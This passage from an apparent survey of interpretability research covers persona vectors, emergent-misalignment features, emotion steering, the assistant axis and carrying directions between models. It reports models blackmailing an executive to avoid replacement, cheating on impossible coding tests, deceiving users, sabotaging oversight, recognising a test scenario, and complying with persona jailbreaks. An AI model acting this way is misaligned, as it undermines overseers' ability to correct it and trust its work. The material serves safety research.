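Concepts that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in another. Accessibility in Qwen-1.5B predicted steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85, and Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their two models in how steerable each behaviour was. These correlations do not show that a vector from one model works in another. The method may also be less useful for character traits than for single words. Steering towards factual answers had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, whereas most of the trait directions below have large effects at middle layers.

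### Persona vectors

A model's choice between answers A and B is limited evidence of its character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are computed from a model's free-form replies instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait, which it uses to produce one group of replies that shows the trait and another that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Researchers can use it to steer the model, or monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto it.

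The same projection can show how fine-tuning has changed a model. Researchers compare the model's activations before and after tuning, and a shift along the flattery vector, for example, suggests that the tuned model will flatter more. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 work as showing that post-training can shape a model's character by pushing it along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Predicting behaviour from such a shift is closer to a forecast than steering is, because nobody chose the vector to fit the tuned model. But researchers have to name the trait first, and they can't conclude much from the size of a shift until they have compared it with behaviour in other tuned models.

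### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Sometimes a trait emerges that researchers would not have thought to name. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A team at OpenAI reproduced it by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

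Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to find what had changed inside the model:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was.
2. They kept 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning.
3. They steered with each of these, looking for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.
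4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most.

The ten strongest features included one that the researchers named "toxic persona", which was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several others concerned sarcasm. The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. An unpleasant or sarcastic character might give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour.

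The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the others, partly because the team had selected the feature using many of the same models. They report, however, that any one misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features. The main features also ranked among the 100 largest increases when the team used only the training data, without the 44 questions.

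Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the evaluation. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. They therefore propose using such features as an early warning. The warning concerns the training data more than the particular model, because the models that failed the evaluation were different ones, trained on a higher proportion of bad data.

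The team got a better test of generality from a kind of misbehaviour they had not used to select the toxic persona feature. They trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before, and the feature was more active. In this one case, a feature found through bad advice and insecure code also responded to a different problem.

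The feature was less informative about what form the misbehaviour would take. Adding it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature.

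### Whether different fine-tunings converge

These differences complicate the idea that all emergently misaligned models move in the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the evidence for this idea. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space, and Arturi and colleagues found that different narrow tasks change overlapping parts of the weights. The 2026 paper adds that a small set of persona directions can be found before any misaligned model exists. A direction that exists beforehand is a better candidate for the cause of misalignment than one taken from a misaligned model, which might only be an effect.

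Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering with a single feature also returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

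The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuned models share one large change and differ in several smaller ones. Someone who knows the shared direction could then predict that a model will become broadly worse, but would need the smaller changes to predict how. (Whether the direction can be mapped from one model family to another belongs with the evidence on carrying directions between models.)

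The convergence may also depend on how mild the training was. Wang and colleagues point out that they compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, so most of the internal representations stayed the same. They also used 120 examples of secure code to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, reducing misaligned answers to 0.1%. The effects of months of varied post-training might be harder to isolate.

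### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion directions make it easier to compare effects across tasks, because researchers can build them without reference to any particular misbehaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

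The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, activity along the vectors changed with how dangerous the dose was. The vectors appear to track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant. High activity along a vector therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting state of the assistant. The researchers stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

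In one experiment, the model chose between 64 activities, two at a time, and each activity received an Elo score based on these choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher ($r$ = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower ($r$ = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, enough on the usual Elo scale to take an activity from winning half of its comparisons to winning about 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector's activation correlated with the scores, the more steering with it tended to raise them ($r$ = 0.85). The results of reading a direction and steering with it rarely agree this closely. For the invented entities in Gemma, a direction that gave a perfect readout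 steered the model the wrong way.

The researchers also tested behaviour more relevant to safety. In one scenario, an assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a set of coding tasks, no honest solution can pass all the tests, so the model has to either admit failure or cheat. Steering strengths are fractions of the typical length of an activation.

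| Test and strength | Vector | Steering against it | No steering | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, 0.05 | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on one coding task, 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on one coding task, 0.05 | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks, 0.1 | Desperate | about 5% | – | about 70% |
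| Cheating on seven coding tasks, 0.1 | Calm | about 65% | – | about 10% |

The same two vectors changed two quite different kinds of misconduct in the direction their names suggest, although the researchers built them from stories unrelated to either. Of the trait directions considered here, these two provide the best evidence of a mapping that generalises across tasks. Steering towards desperation also increased cheating without visible signs of emotion in the text, so the activations can contain information that a reader of the output would miss.

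Other emotions were harder to predict from their names. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while steering against "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Blackmail peaked at a low strength of "angry" and then declined. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result. These cases did not count as blackmail, so a forecast of the blackmail rate alone would have missed the harm.

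Steering shows what happens when researchers raise or lower a vector's activation, but a forecast has to use the vector's natural level. Sofroniew and colleagues compared six versions of the blackmail prompt, running each 50 times. The "desperate" vector was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. Six prompts, all from one scenario, are too few to show how well the vector would predict behaviour elsewhere. The researchers also had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed. The final version's behaviour therefore depended on something besides desperation. Anthropic's work on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives another reason for caution, because only one of several features related to desperation made that model blackmail.

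### The assistant axis

Chat models normally play one character, the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from that character. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive mind. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, and a second language model checked whether the replies were in character. The direction, called the assistant axis, is the mean activation for the ordinary assistant minus the mean over all roles that the model fully adopted.

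This axis closely matches the direction along which the roles vary most. In all three models, that direction runs from fantastical characters to professional roles, and the order of the roles correlates at above 0.92 between every pair of models. On the second direction, Qwen and Llama still correlate at 0.89, but Gemma differs from both. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's direction is almost unrelated to theirs. A direction for similarity to the assistant may therefore be common to chat models, while finer distinctions of character seem to depend on the model.

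Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen often invented a human life story, Gemma tended to adopt non-human characters, and Llama adopted human and non-human identities about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. The axis is a more reliable predictor of whether a model will leave its usual role than of which role it will take up.

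The researchers also used jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. These produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the model received only the request. Steering towards the assistant made harmful replies considerably less common, and the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

Models can also drift along the axis without a jailbreak. Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from the previous reply (0.10). A model's position therefore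 seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written and little on its earlier position.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift predicts harm by giving a model a role and an innocuous question, then making a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied with the request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which correspond to 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The researchers note that the link is weakened by roles such as "angel" and "demon", which are about equally far from the assistant even though the demon complies more often. A reader could predict that difference from the role instructions alone. The experiment does not show whether the axis predicts harm better than the prompt does, which is the minimum standard that testingthewaters proposed for explanations of neurons.

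The axis is more useful for control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for an activation's projection onto the axis $v$, and corrected any activation $h$ that fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the minimum $\tau$ is 4, an activation with a projection of 1.5 receives an extra $2.5v$, which raises its projection to 4. An activation with a projection of 6 is unchanged. They called this activation capping, although here it works as a floor. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum by their results on these benchmarks, so the reduction could be smaller elsewhere. The minimum was close to the ordinary assistant's average projection, so capping also alters many activations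 in ordinary replies.

### From steering to forecasting

A trait direction can support forecasts only if its activation without steering predicts behaviour in situations that researchers did not use to find it. Even large steering effects cannot establish this. A model might cheat whenever researchers steer it towards "desperation" but usually cheat for other reasons, so a low reading on that direction would give false reassurance.

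Most of these studies also use another language model to judge the outcome. For the jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues compared their judge's ratings of 200 replies with a person's and found 91.6% agreement. Errors on that scale could not explain a rise in blackmail from 22% to 72%, but they matter more for weak correlations and rare behaviour. The definitions given to a judge can matter even more. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, so a model could have expressed a wish for more power without being counted as misaligned.

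The tests also cover a narrow range of situations: 44 questions for emergent misalignment, variations on one blackmail plot, seven impossible coding tasks, and simulated conversations on four subjects. Within this range, trait directions support comparative forecasts fairly well. A model warrants more suspicion if its toxic persona feature has risen, and a reply far from the assistant persona is more likely to precede harm. The evidence does not support forecasts of what a particular model will do on a particular prompt, and the reversals Tan and colleagues found give reason to doubt that a single direction will be enough for them.

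Steering usually kept its average effect when prompts changed, but many individual answers moved in the wrong direction. The emotion vectors carried over well from stories to tasks involving blackmail and cheating, and the toxic persona feature responded to a kind of cheating that had not been used to select it. Trait directions also worked after some further training. OpenAI's SAE, trained on activations from pre-training text, still identified the relevant features after fine-tuning, and assistant axes from chat models made the base versions of Gemma and Llama describe themselves more like helpful professionals. Lu and colleagues found the same broad contrast between the assistant and other characters in all three models they studied, but they computed a separate axis for each, and the characters that replaced the assistant differed between models.

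## Carrying a direction from one model to another

The recipes for the assistant axis and the refusal direction worked in several models, but each direction they produced applied to only one model. If researchers could translate directions between models, they could use a finding from one model in another. They cannot simply copy a direction's numbers, because the residual stream may have 2,048 numbers per position in a small model and 8,192 in a large one. Even when two models have the same width, the first number in one does not correspond to the first number in the other.

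### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect that a translation exists. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

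Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing neighbours. For each item, they found the $k$ items with the most similar activations in one model, did the same in the other, and computed the overlap. If $k$ is 5 and the two lists share three items, the overlap is 0.6. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another, and language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models. They suggested that few representations work well for many tasks at once, which leaves fewer options for general models, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

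*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two artefacts in this kind of evidence. Some similarity measures rise with a model's width even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. After a correction based on randomly shuffled items, convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the disappearance can result from how the correction handles the best match over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question.

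### Fitting a map between two models

Even if two models represent the world in the same way, someone still has to work out which direction in one corresponds to which in the other. The usual method is to run the same prompts through both models and fit a linear map from the source's activations $x_i$ to the target's activations $y_i$. Ridge regression chooses the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

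$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - x_i W - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small, so that the map does not fit noise. The prompts need no labels. To carry a difference-of-means direction $\delta$, researchers map the two means and subtract one from the other. The offset cancels, leaving $\delta W$.

The idea is older than language models. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a fitted linear layer to connect the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. The combined network still performed well.

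### Three tools in 110 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether tools carried in this way still work. They used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three tools:

- A refusal direction, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it on harmless requests and, separately, ablated it on harmful ones.
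- A correctness direction, computed from 50 questions as the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. It chooses the answer with the largest projection, on science questions (ARC) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).
- A sentiment probe, computed from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

They compared each carried tool with the one built inside the target:

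$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the result with the tool and $E_0$ is the result without it. If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. For correctness, $E_0$ is the model's accuracy when it picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The ratio means little if the target's own tool does nothing, so the researchers left such cases out. Mistral-7B, for example, normally refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so it served only as a source for refusal.

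The controls were a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target model's own direction, and a random source direction carried through the map, all applied at the same strength as the real tool. The researchers repeated the main experiments five times with newly drawn prompts.

The table shows how the results depended on the prompts used to fit the map. "Ordinary questions" means 5,400 questions from nine subject areas. The sentiment column gives the probe's accuracy, and the other columns give recovery. The targets' own sentiment probes were 89.5% accurate.

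| Map fitted on | Refusal added | Refusal ablated | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like the tool's | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

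The negative figures mean that a direction chose answers less accurately than the model's own probabilities did.

For refusal, most of the improvement came from a few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the ordinary questions, recovery was already 102%, and it was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs. In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs with the first map but declined with the map that included the extra prompts. Model size and family made little difference. Recovery was 101% from the smallest Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one, and 96% in the other direction.

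The 102% is for a single steering strength for each target. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95%. Ablation gained less from the extra prompts because it removes the same direction from every layer, and the best direction varies between layers. When the researchers carried over a separate direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101% of what the target's own per-layer directions achieved.

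The refusal result is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. A map fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts already contains information about where each group lies in the target model, so the source model only has to tell the groups apart for the map to roughly reproduce the target's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built directly in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so transferring one from the source saves little. The 54% from ordinary questions is stronger evidence, because those prompts were not chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

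The results for the other two tools are better evidence for translation. The map was built from candidate answers that were not labelled right or wrong. On ARC, the main direction of variation among those answers in the target was useless for choosing between them (−14%), while the carried direction recovered 88%, about as much as a direction built from 25 labelled questions in the target. With only ten reviews, the carried sentiment probe was nine percentage points more accurate than a probe built from ten labelled reviews in the target. Labels from one model can therefore replace a modest number of labels in another, although a correctness direction built from 200 labelled target questions did better than the carried one.

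### The coverage score

A map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training prompts vary. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score for a tool $\delta$:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

The rows of $X$ are the source's mean-subtracted activations on the map's training prompts. The matrix $S_\lambda$ multiplies the tool's component along an axis by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the total variation of those activations along that axis.

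Suppose the source model has only two numbers in its activations. The prompts vary by 100 along the first axis and by 1 along the second, and the penalty is 1. A tool along the first axis keeps 100/101 of its length, for a score of 0.99. A tool along the second keeps 1/2, for a score of 0.5. A tool that points equally along both, (1, 1), becomes (0.99, 0.5). It scores 0.78 and turns about 18 degrees towards the first axis, where the prompts vary more.

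The turn matters more than the lost length, because researchers rescale a carried direction before using it. In this example, the tool along the second axis would still point the right way after rescaling. But with real data, noise distorts the map most along axes where the prompts hardly vary. If the prompts do not vary along the tool, the map sends it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, ignoring noise, if the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native tools satisfies $\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and the tool, and it can be large enough to make the bound useless.

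In practice the score behaved like a threshold. Refusal runs scoring at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The ordinary questions gave refusal an average score of 0.88. Coverage also explains why these questions did so badly on ARC, even though 600 of them came from it. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

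The score works much better for comparing maps than for comparing models. Across pairs that used the ordinary-question map, its correlation with refusal recovery was −0.05. To choose a source, the researchers instead inserted mapped activations into the target on ordinary prompts and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best possible choice would have given 80%.

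### Failures across subjects

Coverage explains a failure that three members of the same team had reported earlier. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps between 20 pairs of models on either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than the average activation, and negative for worse ones. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average $R^2$ of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on GSM8K and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. In all 20 pairs, $R^2$ was negative whenever a map was tested on the dataset it wasn't fitted on.

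The larger study found the same pattern in nine subject areas. A map fitted on one area had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 there and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, so one linear map can serve several subjects. But a map fitted on eight areas scored −0.62 on the ninth. Gaps in the fitting data explain these failures, but the map still extrapolates poorly, so making it work in a new area requires prompts from that area.

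A good fit is not enough for control either. *Thinking in Different Spaces* blended a stronger model's mapped activations into a weaker model on questions that only the stronger one had answered correctly. This corrected about a quarter of the errors on average, but the figure is inflated because it uses the best of 128 combinations of layers and strength for each pair. The map's $R^2$ was almost uncorrelated with the share of errors corrected (−0.07). In the later study, fit measured on the tool's own prompts did correlate with refusal recovery across maps (0.74). Fit where the tool operates therefore seems to matter more than average fit.

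### A mapped misalignment direction

Refusal is a convenient test because the prompts that produce it are well known, but emergent misalignment is harder to test. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and computed each one's misalignment direction, the mean activation after fine-tuning minus the mean before it. Syed measured the outcome by counting how many of 115 replies, mostly to prompts unrelated to programming, contained code or references to insecure code.

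Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by 21 to 51 replies. Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models, and 6 of the 12 mapped directions also worked, reducing the count by 13 to 46. But all six failed the control test, which required random directions to have less than half of the real direction's effect. The models' own directions passed this test in Llama, Qwen and Ministral, while Gemma's result depended on the random seed.

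The length of the vectors may explain much of this. Syed gave each random vector the same length as the direction under test. In Llama, random vectors as long as the model's own direction changed at most 2 of 115 replies, but random vectors as long as the one mapped from Qwen removed at least 23 cases. The mapped vector was therefore probably much longer, and a long enough vector in any direction may stop a model from writing code. The pattern of successes fits this explanation. Fine-tuning separated the activations most in Gemma, followed by Qwen, Ministral and Llama. Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none.

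Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts and worked at the final layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps between models fit worse than at the middle layers. The experiment shows that a large change in behaviour is poor evidence of transfer without controls, but given these limits it does not show that misalignment directions cannot be translated between models. Nobody has yet repeated it with a map known to have good coverage. That would require prompts on which misalignment shows up in the activations, and nobody would know which prompts those are for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

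### Carrying probes and steering vectors

A probe and a steering vector need different treatment when they move between models. A steering vector goes forward through the map from source to target. To use model A's probe $w_A$ in model B, one can instead map B's activation $h_B$ back into A and score it there, which is the same as applying a new probe in B:

$$w_A^\top (M_{B \to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B$$

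Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this difference arises because the probes were scored by AUROC, which leaves little room for differences near the top of its scale. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and still did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

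Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance to decide which role transferred better, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by those thresholds. Their maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so poor coverage may account for some of the loss. It may also explain results in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), where a steering vector for Bulgarian succeeded 31% of the time in Gemma-2-2B but 1% of the time when carried over from the 9-billion-parameter version. Vectors for languages common in web text transferred better.

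Success rates can also make transfer look better than it is. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs, in which translated directions had a win rate of 71.0% and native ones 68.0%. Even the native directions were only 2.3 points above the baseline of 65.7%, and the difference between translated and native directions was not statistically significant.

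### Shared features and what models do with them

Two models can hold the same information and use it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a problem correctly, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that models share the information without using it. But the probes' small advantage over guessing suggests they probably found little of what determines correctness, so removing it was unlikely to change many answers.

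They also report that models are much alike before the layer at which correctness becomes readable and very different after it, with centred kernel alignment (CKA) falling from 0.875 to 0.274. CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs and is 1 for a perfect match. Armstrong and colleagues found no such collapse on their own prompts, where CKA averaged 0.84 three quarters of the way through the models and 0.76 at the last layer. A more robust finding is that untrained models scored higher than trained ones in Usama and Chang's comparison (0.864 against 0.612), so high similarity can come from a shared design instead of from anything the models have learned.

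A dictionary of features allows a more detailed comparison than a single score. SAEs normally belong to one model, and separately trained ones differ even when only the random seed changes. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a feature with a given number is meant to represent the same thing in all four. During training, the models' feature strengths count equally in determining which features are active for a piece of text, except that half of the time only one model's strengths are used, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

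The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. A new model could be attached to the frozen dictionary by training only that model's encoder and decoder. An instruction-tuned Llama attached this way did as well as it did with its own SAE. Only 17% of the shared labels clearly identified a feature in at least one model, but those labels also carried over to the others, with an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four models.

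Training rewards the models for selecting the same features, so agreement about when a feature is active partly reflects the method. A feature's effect on the output is a better test, because training does not reward agreement on it. Scores for these effects had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Steering with the same feature often pushed every model towards the same concept, but features that only detected particular tokens never steered any of the models. A label written for one model is therefore a reasonable guess about what activates the feature in another, but a weaker guess about its effect on that model's output.

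### Translation between models and prediction of behaviour

Recovery measures a carried tool against the target's own tool, so a carried tool with 100% recovery has all the native tool's faults. Qwen2.5-1.5B's own sentiment probe was only 67% accurate, and a perfect copy would be no better. A translated refusal direction would presumably also miss what the original misses, such as many refusals of unclear requests. A map between models can identify which direction in the target has the same role as a known direction in the source, but it can't show what the target will do in circumstances where nobody has tested either direction.

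*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* makes the same distinction between experiments that change the model and keep the concept, as Agarwal's did, and experiments that keep the model and the vector but change the deployment setting. Armstrong and colleagues' experiments are of the first kind. They tested refusal on 64 held-out instructions of the same sort as those that defined the direction, and they never used the correctness and sentiment tools to steer. Their results make it easier to reuse a local mapping in another model, but they don't make the mapping more general.

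Carried directions worked on new prompts of the same kind, and worked nearly as well when the extra prompts used to fit the map came from other datasets. The maps did not work for subject areas missing from their training prompts. Further training did little to impair transfer. When the map was fitted with suitable prompts, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools recovered 93–101% when carried between base and instruction-tuned models, and the ARC tool recovered 61–92%. Across model families, refusal, correctness and sentiment directions transferred well through a newly fitted map for each pair, but the one attempt to carry a misalignment direction produced effects that random directions could largely match.

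## Models trained to translate activations into words

A direction transferred from one model to another still represents a single property that researchers chose beforehand, such as refusal or sentiment. A more ambitious approach is to train a language model to describe whatever whole activations contain. If these descriptions also predicted how the model being described would behave, they would come close to a general mapping from internal state to behaviour.

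### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, its own activation $h$ at each placeholder becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

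where $v$ is an activation from the target, the model under study. This keeps the direction of $v$ but gives it the length of $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A $v$ of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle has no information about the original activation's length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

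- questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should adopt;
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations in the text.

The last kind of training example needs no labels, so any text can supply it. In all three kinds, the answer is in the surrounding text, but in the tests it was not, which made them harder. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was an encoded instruction that Llama-3.3-70B followed but would not reveal, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, prompting the target model in clever ways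 worked better than the oracle.

The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so these results are evidence that a translation can still work after the model it was learned from is trained further. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also gave the oracles the difference between the activations of an original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt. From this the oracles could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated. Variety in the training data helped, and the oracle trained on all three kinds of task did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

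### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle mostly requires questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for everything an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judged descriptions by whether another model could rebuild the activation from them. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) works in four steps:

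1. Record an activation $h$ from one layer of the target, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. Feed $h$ to the verbalizer, a copy of the target that receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description $z$.
3. Feed $z$ to the reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the same layer, which produces an activation $\hat h(z)$.
4. Adjust both copies to make $\hat h(z)$ closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

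The loss is the average squared error, and researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

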